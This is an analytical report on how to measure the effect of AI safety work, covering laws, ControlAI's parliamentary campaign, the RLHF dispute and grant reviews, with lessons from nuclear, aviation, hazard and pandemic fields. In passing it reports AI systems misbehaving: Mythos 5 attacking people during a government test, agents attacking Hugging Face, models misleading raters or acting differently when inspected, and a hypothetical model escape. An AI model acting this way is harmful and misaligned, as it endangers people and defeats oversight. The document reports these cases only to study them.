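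Several assessments evaluate a law's text or the documents it requires. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale, found only partial or vague alignment, and judged the regime "foundational but limited". A law could score well on such a test without changing anything, and a company might fix a serious fault for fear of a law that scored badly.

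*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the companies' own safety plans, which both California and the EU rely on. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to send the EU's AI Office a plan that meets certain criteria. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own plan, though it is unclear what would count as a breach. The fines could encourage vague plans, since a company that promises less has less to breach. Grading plans written before and after the rules took effect would help show whether that has happened.

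Indices that grade companies' safety practices have a similar limit, because they measure effort rather than risk. A company might deserve to go from a C to a B for publishing a better plan and hiring auditors, in the same year that a much more capable model raises its risk from 0.1% to 0.5%. It would be worth checking whether companies with better grades have fewer dangerous incidents, but with only six companies, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

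Government AI institutes are in some ways easier to evaluate than laws, because their work with developers can leave a dated trail of reported flaws, fixes and repeat tests. The developers made the improvements behind the roughly 40-fold increase in the time AISI's specialists needed to defeat a model's safeguards, but some of that increase may be due to AISI. To work out how much, an evaluator would have to know which flaws the developers had already found. If an institute reports 20 flaws and the company fixes 15, but its own staff already knew about nine of those 15, the institute can claim credit for at most six fixes. The evaluator should also subtract any harm or danger the institute creates, such as when Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test in July 2026.

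### A campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. It began contacting British legislators in December 2024 with no contacts among them, and its team working on Parliament grew to about three people. A 2026 assessment co-written by lgonza covered 16 months of the campaign and compared it with eight others, mostly on climate and foreign policy. The assessors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They clearly disclose this conflict of interest.

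| Link in the chain | Evidence by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Briefings | More than 160 meetings |
| Support | 125 legislators signed a statement, 93 of them at Westminster |
| Public statements | 20 on extinction risk from superintelligence |
| Parliamentary action | Two debates in the House of Lords, one amendment tabled |
| New law | None |
| Change in what developers do | No data |
| Lower probability of catastrophe | No data |

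The evidence for the first few links is good. Signatures are public, and the statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, so signing it is a fairly serious commitment. The amendment, tabled in March 2026, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with ControlAI's input, which is close to conclusive evidence that ControlAI helped to produce it.

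It is harder to tell how many legislators would have signed or spoken out anyway. About 48.5% of the previously uncommitted politicians whom ControlAI met later signed, but those who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who decline. The assessors argue that ControlAI must have been the major contributor because legislators elsewhere hadn't spoken out so strongly. But Britain also differs from other countries in other ways. It held the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and set up one of the first government institutes to test AI models.

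ControlAI could have measured its effect on signatures quite cheaply by inviting legislators in random order. If, after six months, 10% of those invited had signed, compared with 2% of those not yet invited, the invitations would have added about 8 percentage points. This estimate would be a little low, because legislators talk to each other and some of the effect would have spread to those not yet invited.

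The campaign recruited about 94 legislators a year, or 31 for each member of staff working on Parliament. By the assessors' figures, Zero Hour, a climate campaign and the closest comparison in structure, recruited about 45 a year with one or two such staff, or between 22 and 45 each. Either campaign could therefore have been more efficient, though the assessors conclude that ControlAI's was. Recruitment also seems to have slowed. ControlAI already counted more than 110 supporters in its impact report for 2025, which leaves fewer than 15 recruited over the next four months.

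The assessors acknowledge that signatures aren't the same as policy, yet they conclude that ControlAI is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Their evidence shows that three people can persuade a lot of politicians to sign a statement, which is a real achievement, but it doesn't support that conclusion. The assessment gives no budget for the campaign and no estimate of its effect on risk, and it doesn't compare ControlAI with any other work on AI safety.

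To complete the calculation, suppose the campaign raises the chance that Parliament adopts the shutdown power from 1% to 5%, and the power would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 basis points. The expected reduction is 4% of 10 basis points, or 0.4 basis points. Nobody has good evidence for any of these three numbers, and past campaigns help only a little with the first two. The assessors chose well-known and relatively successful campaigns, including one that led to Britain's Climate Change Act, so their sample can't show how often such campaigns fail.

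When the assessment appeared, the House of Commons hadn't yet considered the amendment. Sobel has also introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

### Which research would anyone use?

The effects of a research result are harder to trace than those of an amendment, because they may appear years later in another organisation's product. Paul Christiano, who led research on training AI with human feedback at OpenAI, suggested imagining that a huge amount of computing power arrived unexpectedly and immediately made AI dangerously capable, then asking which safety techniques the leading developers would use.

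Christiano's first answer was training models on human feedback, using the best evaluations of their behaviour that people could manage. Research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing cases before a human judge, might help people make those evaluations. He also expected some benefit from training models on examples designed to make them fail. He expected some from earlier arguments about how AI systems might deceive people, since these could help developers recognise warning signs and pause. He saw only a modest chance that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would expose a serious problem in time.

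The test is useful because it excludes work that developers would ignore. But a technique can pass even if commercial researchers would have invented it anyway, and being used doesn't make it effective. A fuller estimate of what safety researchers contributed, given that the dangerous AI arrives, would be

chance that developers use it × chance that it wouldn't otherwise be ready × risk it removes

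A technique that developers are likely to use can be a less valuable achievement than one they probably won't use. Suppose developers are 90% likely to use one technique, there is a 20% chance that it wouldn't exist without safety researchers, and it removes 2 percentage points of risk if used. Its expected contribution is 0.36 points. A more unusual technique has a 10% chance of being used and a 90% chance that nobody else would have developed it. If it removes 5 points when used, its expected contribution is 0.45 points.

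Christiano acknowledged that most safety research has its effect indirectly, by speeding up later research or giving people practice. He also thought the people on developers' safety teams and the way companies govern themselves would matter a lot, though they would be harder to trace to particular work. A list of techniques in use will leave out these effects.

### The dispute over human feedback

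In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. In the usual version, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a language model into ChatGPT. By Christiano's test, RLHF is one of the most successful products of safety research, but some people concerned about AI risk think it made the world more dangerous.

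Christiano defends the work by arguing that, before 2017, most researchers thought it impractical to train AI on costly human judgements, so few were interested in what would go wrong if it worked. Once RLHF existed, they could study how it fails in real systems, for example when models learn to mislead the people rating them. He also argues that more ambitious proposals, including debate, use many of the same components, and that solving the basic problem first taught people how to turn alignment theory into working software.

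Critics reply that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI. In an online exchange in early 2023, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier to much less public excitement. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and helped set off a race between Microsoft and Google. The critic estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

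Christiano thought that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that the free, convenient chat interface mattered more. The underlying model had also improved since GPT-3. He argued that people were underestimating what language models could do and would soon have realized it anyway.

A rough natural experiment followed in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that sometimes threatened and insulted users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, the critic said, its behaviour showed that the simpler method couldn't produce a product people would pay for. Others pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't, which suggested that Microsoft had trained it badly. Bing's chatbot could also search the web, so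 users could plant text for it to find. The episode settled very little, because it offered only one comparison, between products that differed in at least three ways.

The two sides' estimates of the speed-up differ greatly:

| Cause | Estimated by | Advanced AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
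| The release of ChatGPT | The critic | 8 to 16 weeks |

These are guesses, and Christiano called his first one wild, but the differences between them are large enough to change whether RLHF seems to have reduced or increased the risk. Suppose RLHF lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points through better alignment, and each year of lost preparation adds 2 points. Bringing advanced AI forward by three days adds 0.016 points, so RLHF reduced the risk by about 0.084 points overall. Bringing it forward by eight weeks adds 0.31 points, so RLHF increased the risk by about 0.21 points. The break-even point is 18 days. Two people could therefore agree on the benefit of RLHF and the value of preparation time, but still disagree about whether the research should have happened.

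People disagree about how much lost time matters. Christiano thinks losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because few people were working on safety then and they had only weak models to study. He also expects slower early progress would have led to a faster and more dangerous rush later. A critic who rejects both points would think each lost week did more harm.

Christiano argues that safety researchers developed RLHF before it had much commercial value, and that companies would have developed it once it did. The early work would then have given safety researchers some years of practice while hardly speeding up commercial use. If so, it is consistent to credit the work with advancing safety research while treating the harm from its commercial use as inevitable. The benefit depends on researchers having used those years well, and Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up research didn't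 work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He regards this as the best argument against the work's impact, since researchers could have studied something else and waited for better models.

Christiano seems to have a somewhat better case on how much RLHF sped up AI, because several companies had strong reasons to make chatbots behave well and would have kept trying until something worked. But the benefit is no better established than the harm. Nobody has shown how much less likely a catastrophe is because developers learned to use human feedback a few years early.

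### Reviews of grants and training programmes

Few funders publish detailed reviews of their old grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at 23 grants from a fund that supports work on the long-term future, much of it on AI. At least two years had passed since each grant. Sempere did a quick online search for each recipient and judged the results against what the fund had hoped for:

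| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere sums this up as a success rate of 30 to 40%. In the table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, and these received 41% of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes had succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Some of these six may have succeeded, because some recipients whom Sempere followed up had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He left out another five grants because of a possible conflict of interest.

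These rates describe how often projects went as planned. One recipient, Robert Miles, received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000, though interest in AI was growing anyway. Sempere puts the cost at about 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income, and calls both cheap. But he says the important question is whether the viewers become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way. Unless we know that, we can't convert a cost per view into a cost per basis point of risk reduced.

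Sempere also noticed that people who had already done similar work tended to do better with their grants. A fund could raise its success rate by choosing more of them. But someone who was already doing the work unpaid might well have continued without the grant, so a higher success rate could come with a smaller effect per dollar.

Training programmes for new safety researchers raise the same problem. The share of graduates who later work on AI safety overstates a programme's effect, because these programmes select people who already want to do that work. A fairer comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of graduates and 45% of those applicants end up in the field, the programme added about 15 researchers per hundred graduates. With 50 people in each group, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −4 to 34 points, so a programme would have to combine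 several years of applicants to get a clear result. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether graduates took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled, or whether some later used their training to make AI more capable.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

The most disputed grant in AI safety is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, over three years from 2017. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the grant's main purpose was a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee safety and governance. It expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, which was a good prediction.

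The announcement also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a good reason to want an independent review, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

Among the early critics, Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that if OpenAI wasn't working on problems relevant to superintelligence, its existence would draw attention and money away from groups that were. Later critics were more concerned that the grant had helped OpenAI move faster and had encouraged people who worried about AI risk to take jobs there. Supporters answer that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the money and would probably have raised its next round of funding sooner.

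People began publicly debating the seat's value in November 2023, when the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Karnofsky had left the board by then, but Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within days and Toner lost her seat. Critics took this as proof that the board never had real power. Defenders point out that Altman might well not have returned, in which case the same grant would look very influential. One failed attempt is weak evidence of how much influence the seat could have been expected to provide in 2017.

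Even supporters of the grant can believe the harms were large. One supporter thought it was probably the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, because it bought influence over OpenAI cheaply. But the same person estimated that people with similar concerns about AI had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, and thought most of them would have worked there without the grant. This supporter said that speeding up the race by 0.001% to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade. A sceptic in the same discussion was inclined to think that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the extra focus, but said a decent argument could change that view.

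When it is this uncertain whether the grant reduced or increased the risk, the expected effect is much smaller than either side's estimate. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the grant reduced the risk by 10 basis points and a 40% chance that it increased the risk by 10, the expected reduction is only 2 basis points. If the two chances are equal, it is zero. Better evidence about the direction of the effect would therefore be more useful here than a precise estimate of its size.

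Open Philanthropy had planned to look for such evidence through informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. One of its questions was whether the partnership had made "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Process tracing suits that question, since minutes and emails might show that a decision changed after Karnofsky objected. People who later searched for a published review couldn't find one. Some who know more about the grant have suggested that it improved things, but that confidentiality prevents them from explaining how.

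## How engineering and natural-hazard fields measure prevented disasters

Nuclear regulators, airlines and disaster agencies can't observe the accidents they prevented either. But they have decades of data, and several have made numerical estimates of their success that anyone can compare with later events.

### Reactor risk models and the record of accidents

Probabilistic risk assessment became the standard way to estimate the danger from nuclear reactors after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Analysts estimate how often each component fails and combine the estimates using event trees and fault trees. The main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year of reactor operation.

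Critics soon attacked the study's estimates of overall risk, and after an independent review the NRC announced in 1978 that it did not regard them as reliable (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). One weakness was the assumption that safeguards fail independently. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima plant. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

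The world's reactors have now run for long enough to compare the models with the record:

| Basis of the estimate | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' figures for three newer designs | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million |
| Models of existing US plants | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| US record (1 accident in about 3,840 reactor-years) | 1 in 3,840 |
| World record to 2012 (8 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years) | 1 in 1,900 |

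Raju argues that the record rules out the manufacturers' figures, even if safety has improved greatly over time. The NRC objects that world averages don't account for differences between reactors or for changes operators have made since each accident. The objection is fair for newer designs, because no reactor of those designs has melted down.

The models of existing American plants fit the record better. A typical one gives about 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17%, so the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania doesn't refute them. The world record is harder to explain. At the same rate, we would expect 0.76 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. There were six, counting Fukushima's three meltdowns as one, and the chance of at least that many is about 1 in 7,000. Either reactors in other places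 and earlier decades were much more dangerous than American ones are today, or the models leave out important dangers, and probably both are true. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) notes that the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the notable near misses at US plants between 2000 and 2010.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates the benefit of a safety measure by running the same risk model with and without it and subtracting one result from the other, which partly cancels many of the model's errors. The owners of Beznau, a Swiss nuclear plant, spent about half a billion dollars on safety systems in protected bunkers, and the plant's estimated core damage frequency fell sharply around 1990. The method can't value protection against a danger missing from the model, so a model that leaves out tsunamis would show no benefit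 from a sea wall, though it may correctly estimate the benefit of a spare pump.

### Adding up near misses

The 1978 review also recommended that the NRC analyse precursors, events that complete part of the path to a disaster. After Three Mile Island, it set up a programme to do this. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that analysts take a computer model of the plant, mark whatever failed in the event as failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

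Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant's outside power while one of its two diesel generators is broken. If the other generator has a 4% chance of failing, and the operators then have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage given the outage and the broken generator is 0.4%. If the generator is instead broken for a month but the power never goes out, analysts calculate how much the broken generator raised the probability of core damage during that month. The NRC calls an event a precursor if that probability or increase is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

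The worst precursor on the NRC's list happened at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, when an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that disabled one reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC puts the probability of core damage at 40%. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, a failed power supply gave operators false readings, and the NRC's estimate is 30%.

The sum of these probabilities approximates the expected number of accidents, as Wheatley and colleagues explain. The significant precursors on the NRC's list between June 1973 and January 1979 add up to about 0.9 core-damage accidents. Three Mile Island followed in March 1979. The close match is partly luck, and the NRC did the analysis after the accident, but regulators could have recognized the near misses as a warning beforehand. Significant precursors from 1980 to mid-2024 add up to only about 0.06, although more reactors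 were running for most of that time. The most recent significant precursor was in 2002.

Wheatley and colleagues estimate from precursors that the core damage frequency at US plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. They attribute this to new equipment and the lessons of the accident, which the NRC turned into an action plan. The accident record provides a partial check on their estimate. The NRC put the core damage frequency for 1969 to 1979 at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, and American reactors have since run for more than 3,000 reactor-years without core damage. At the 1969 to 1979 rate, we would expect about seven core damage accidents in that time, and the chance of none would be 0.1%.

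The risk almost certainly fell, but by the rule of three, 3,000 reactor-years without an accident only put the new rate below about 1 per 1,000, a fall of at least a little more than half. The evidence for the rest of the hundredfold reduction comes from the precursors, so it depends on the models used to analyse them. No one can say precisely how much of the fall the reforms caused, because no American reactor kept operating without them. Reactors in Western Europe and Canada are a poor control group because their operators also learned from Three Mile Island.

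Counting near misses can mislead if the count ignores how serious each one was. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The NRC finds no statistically significant trend over the decade in the total yearly risk from all precursors.

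### Scoring safety measures against past crashes

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major accidents that killed 841 people. The government and the airline industry responded by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to reduce the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years. An article in AeroSafety World (2007), by a government safety analyst who took part, describes how the team measured its progress.

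It began with a fixed list of past accidents and gave each a score for severity. Working groups reconstructed the sequence of events in selected crashes and proposed measures that might have interrupted it. The group studying crashes into terrain examined ten accidents in detail and came up with 106 possible measures. The team discarded those that were impractical or weak, then estimated how much each remaining measure would have reduced the risk of each accident on the list. It also tracked how far airlines had put the measures into practice. In simplified form, the share of risk that one measure removes is

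Σ (severity × share of that accident's risk removed × share of fleet covered) / Σ severity

where each sum runs over all the accidents. Suppose there were three accidents, with severities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. A cockpit warning system would have cut the risk of the first by 80%, done nothing about the second and cut the risk of the third by 50%. If 90% of aircraft have it, it removes (0.8 + 0 + 0.1) × 0.9 / 1.7, or about 48% of the risk.

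The team used this method to estimate that its programme had removed 73% of the risk by late 2007. It put the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year once the plan was fully in place. GAO, Congress's auditor, had been cautiously positive at the start. Its *Aviation Safety* found that the initiative addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997.

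The 73% comes from expert scores, but people can also count crashes. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, reports in *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) that the fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. If both figures were exact and covered the same period, the team's measures would have left 27% of the original risk, and everything else would have reduced that to 17%. It is encouraging that the two figures are compatible, but this doesn't confirm the team's share. The number of crashes would have been the same if the team's measures had removed only 50% of the risk and new aircraft had made up the difference.

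Even the observed fall is uncertain, because serious crashes are now rare. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over those 23 years, equivalent in fatality risk to 13.9 crashes that kill everyone on board. That is about 0.6 such crashes a year, so a single one can dominate the figures for several years.

American regulators use similar reasoning for cars. Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation*, explain that analysts count the deaths a new device might have prevented and multiply by its effectiveness. If some cars already have the device, the count is too low, so analysts divide it by

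1 − share of cars with the device × effectiveness

Suppose 1,000 people a year die in a certain kind of crash, and 20% of cars already have a device that prevents 30% of such deaths. Without the device, there would have been about 1,064 deaths. With it in every car, there would be about 745, so requiring it would save about 255 lives a year. Aiken and Brumbaugh warn that this approach is hard to apply to emerging dangers, because there are no past deaths to count.

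A list of past accidents also gives little weight to a kind of crash that hasn't happened for years. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The NTSB, the agency that investigates air accidents, concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters and took no timely action. The NTSB included the failure to review this data in its finding of probable cause.

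### Valuing flood and earthquake protection in advance

A town that raises its houses above flood level may wait fifty years for the flood. Analysts can estimate the benefit sooner from records of how often floods of each depth occur and damage curves that show how much harm each depth does to a building. They multiply each depth's frequency by its damage and add up the results to get the expected annual loss. The estimated benefit is the difference between this loss with and without the protection.

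Suppose a house has a 4% chance each year of a flood that does $60,000 of damage, and a 1% chance of a deeper flood that does $120,000. Its expected loss is $3,600 a year. Raising the house would prevent all damage from the first flood and limit damage from the second to $20,000, which cuts the expected loss to $200 a year and saves $3,400 a year on average. Over 75 years, with future savings discounted at 2.2% a year, that is worth about $124,000. If the work costs $40,000, each dollar spent saves about $3.10. At a 7% discount rate, each dollar saves only about $1.20.

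The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, applied this kind of calculation to more than two decades of federal grants for disaster protection. Its *Mitigation Saves* (2019) estimates that $27 billion of grants will save $160 billion, or about $6 for each dollar. The ratio is 7 to 1 for river floods, 5 to 1 for wind, and 3 to 1 for both earthquakes and wildfires.

Engineers can test the inputs against real disasters. Somewhere in the United States floods every year, so they can compare actual damage with the curves. After a flood, they can also use the water level to work out how much damage a raised house would have suffered at its original height. But the ratio is an average over the projects that agencies chose to fund, and the next dollar could prevent less damage if agencies fund the best projects first. The sponsors also had an interest in the result. The US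 housing department paid for the 2019 edition, and the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) lists the federal disaster agency, a building-code organisation and an insurance industry institute among the funders of earlier editions.

### Simulating a world without the treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. There is no second atmosphere without the treaty to compare ours with, so atmospheric scientists simulate one. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated an atmosphere in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone layer had disappeared by 2065.

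The chemistry is well supported. Laboratory experiments established how chlorine destroys ozone, and the models reproduce the ozone losses measured before the treaty took effect. Scientists also track the chemicals themselves to check whether countries comply. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The 3% growth rate is far less certain than the chemistry because it is an assumption about what governments and companies would have done without the treaty. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and alarm about the ozone hole might have led other countries to act separately. If production would have grown by only 1% a year, or levelled off, the treaty prevented less damage than the simulation suggests. Any estimate of what AI companies would have done without a law has the same problem,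 and AI risk also has no equivalent of the chemistry used to calculate the damage.

Climate scientists use simulated worlds to work out how much of the risk of an extreme event comes from greenhouse gas emissions. They run a climate model many times with the emissions and many times without them, then count how often the event occurs in each set. If P₁ is its probability with the emissions and P₀ its probability without them, the fraction of the risk attributable to the emissions is

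1 − P₀/P₁

This is the formula for relative risk reduction, applied to a harmful act instead of a protective one. It gives the share of today's risk that would not exist without the emissions. If a heatwave occurs in 200 of 10,000 simulated summers with the emissions and in 50 of 10,000 without them, the fraction is 1 − 50/200, or 75%.

The answer can depend heavily on the wording of the question. After a severe heatwave in Russia in 2010, one group of researchers concluded that it was mainly natural, while another concluded that warming had made it much more likely. A later study, led by Friederike Otto, showed that these findings were compatible. Warming had added only a little to the temperature, but the expected frequency of such a heatwave had risen from about once every 99 years in the 1960s to once every 33 years in the 2000s. By the formula, about two-thirds of the risk in the 2000s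 was due to the change since the 1960s. An AI safeguard could also make a catastrophe much rarer while barely reducing the harm if one occurred, or the reverse.

### Finding asteroids without moving them

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, a risk of about 0.02% per century. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90% of the near-Earth asteroids of this size. Astronomers have now found about 95%, and none of these will hit the Earth in the next century. Only the undiscovered 5% still pose a risk, so the estimated risk for the next century falls to about 0.001%.

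Like a test of an AI model, the survey changed only what people knew, not the asteroids' paths. It had a 0.019% chance of finding an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, which would have raised the estimated chance of an impact to nearly 100%. In early 2025, the estimated chance that a much smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero within days as astronomers refined their calculation of its orbit.

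A survey reduces the actual risk only if people can act on a bad result. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, so deflection is at least possible. If deflection would work 80% of the time for a large asteroid found early enough, the survey and the ability to deflect together reduce the risk from 0.02% to about 0.005% per century, or by 1.5 basis points. A good result also stays valid much longer for an asteroid than for an AI model, because astronomers can predict most orbits a century ahead, while a developer may replace a tested model within months.

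### What the Year 2000 problem proved

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars worldwide to find and repair these programs before the date changed. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Italy, Russia and South Korea also had little trouble, although they had started late or spent much less than the United States and Britain.

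Sceptics take this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated and most of the money was wasted. The countries that did little to prepare look like a control group, and they were fine. Many small American businesses and schools had also prepared little, and those whose computers failed could usually repair them afterwards.

Defenders of the effort reply that countries that did little still benefited from much of the repair work, because computer users everywhere bought software from the same suppliers, who had already fixed it for their American and British customers. Suppose a country's systems contain 100 dangerous faults, and suppliers fix 90 of them for everyone. A country that does nothing will have only ten left, so comparing it with a country that fixes those too measures only the benefit of fixing the last ten. Late starters could also copy tested repairs, and some relied less on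 computers.

Engineers could show directly that the faults were real by setting a computer's clock forward and watching its programs fail, which is a controlled experiment on one machine. Some faults remained after the repairs. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their babies' risk of Down's syndrome.

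The two readings conflict less if we ask what each additional dollar achieved. Repairing the programs that ran banks, power grids and hospitals probably prevented serious harm, because tests had shown that such programs could fail. But countries that spent little had few serious problems at the new year, which suggests that much of the later spending, on less important systems, achieved little. Neither argument is enough to tell whether there would have been a national disaster without the repairs. Organisations could have learned more by leaving a random sample of unimportant computers unrepaired and recording how many failed, but they had little reason to, since their goal was to avoid failures.

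### Which of these conditions AI meets

Most of these measurements were possible because researchers had known mechanisms, stable base rates, repeated trials and many precursors to work with. AI meets each of these conditions only partly or hardly at all.

Engineers know how a pump fails, and chemists know how chlorine destroys ozone. Some kinds of AI misuse are almost as well understood. For example, the steps needed to make a biological weapon are partly known, so analysts can at least ask which step a safeguard makes harder. Nobody has a comparable list of steps that would lead to loss of control of an AI. Engineers fixing the Year 2000 bug could set a computer's clock forward and see the fault, but AI developers have no equally simple way to test how a model would behave with real power.

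Stable base rates are the condition that AI most clearly fails to meet. A reactor can run for decades with the same basic design, and the frequency of floods usually changes slowly, so old records of both can still be useful. Leading AI models and what people let them do change several times a year, so ten years of data on AI would mostly describe models that nobody uses any more.

More than a billion people use AI, but a billion harmless conversations are much weaker evidence of safety than a billion independent trials would be. Most conversations give a model no opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and copies of the same model share the same faults. If a rare instruction makes one copy dangerous, it may make every copy dangerous, much as one tsunami disabled nearly all of Fukushima's generators. Unlike a pump, a model may also behave differently because someone is inspecting it.

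Precursors are the most promising of the four. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during a government test and the eleven months without a biology filter on Anthropic's contractor platforms were all partial failures that an analyst could study as the NRC studies a fire. It is harder to estimate how likely each was to lead to catastrophe. For example, if a model escaped from a test environment, an analyst might estimate a 5% chance that it could then have copied itself elsewhere unnoticed, a 20% chance that nobody would then have regained control, and a 1% chance that this would have ended in catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% probability of catastrophe, given the escape. The NRC can base such figures partly on thousands of tests of pumps and generators, but for AI they are guesses, and multiplying them compounds their errors.

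The comparison over time could still be useful if the same analysts applied the same assumptions to every incident and revised old scores whenever those assumptions changed. Developers could also organise the work as the NRC does. Its analysts are independent of the staff who license reactors, plant owners get 30 days to comment on a finding, and the NRC then publishes the detailed analysis. Outside researchers can't build a similar record from the incident reports California collects because they aren't public.

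## What biosecurity and epidemic policy have learned about measuring prevention

In October 2019, two American organisations published a ranking of 195 countries by how well they could handle an epidemic. COVID-19 appeared about two months later, so researchers could compare the scores with how the countries fared. Nobody has been able to make such a comparison for an AI safety score.

### A preparedness score meets a pandemic

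The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security built the Global Health Security Index from 140 questions, which researchers answered mainly from public documents. The questions fall into six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the political and economic risks that could hamper a response. Overall scores run from 0 to 100. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* lists the weights within each category. Laboratory systems, for example, make up 26.1% of the detection score, and practising response plans 13.7% of the response score.

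The United States ranked first with a score of 83.5, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54. In 2020 the two top-ranked countries had some of the highest death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand kept the virus out almost completely.

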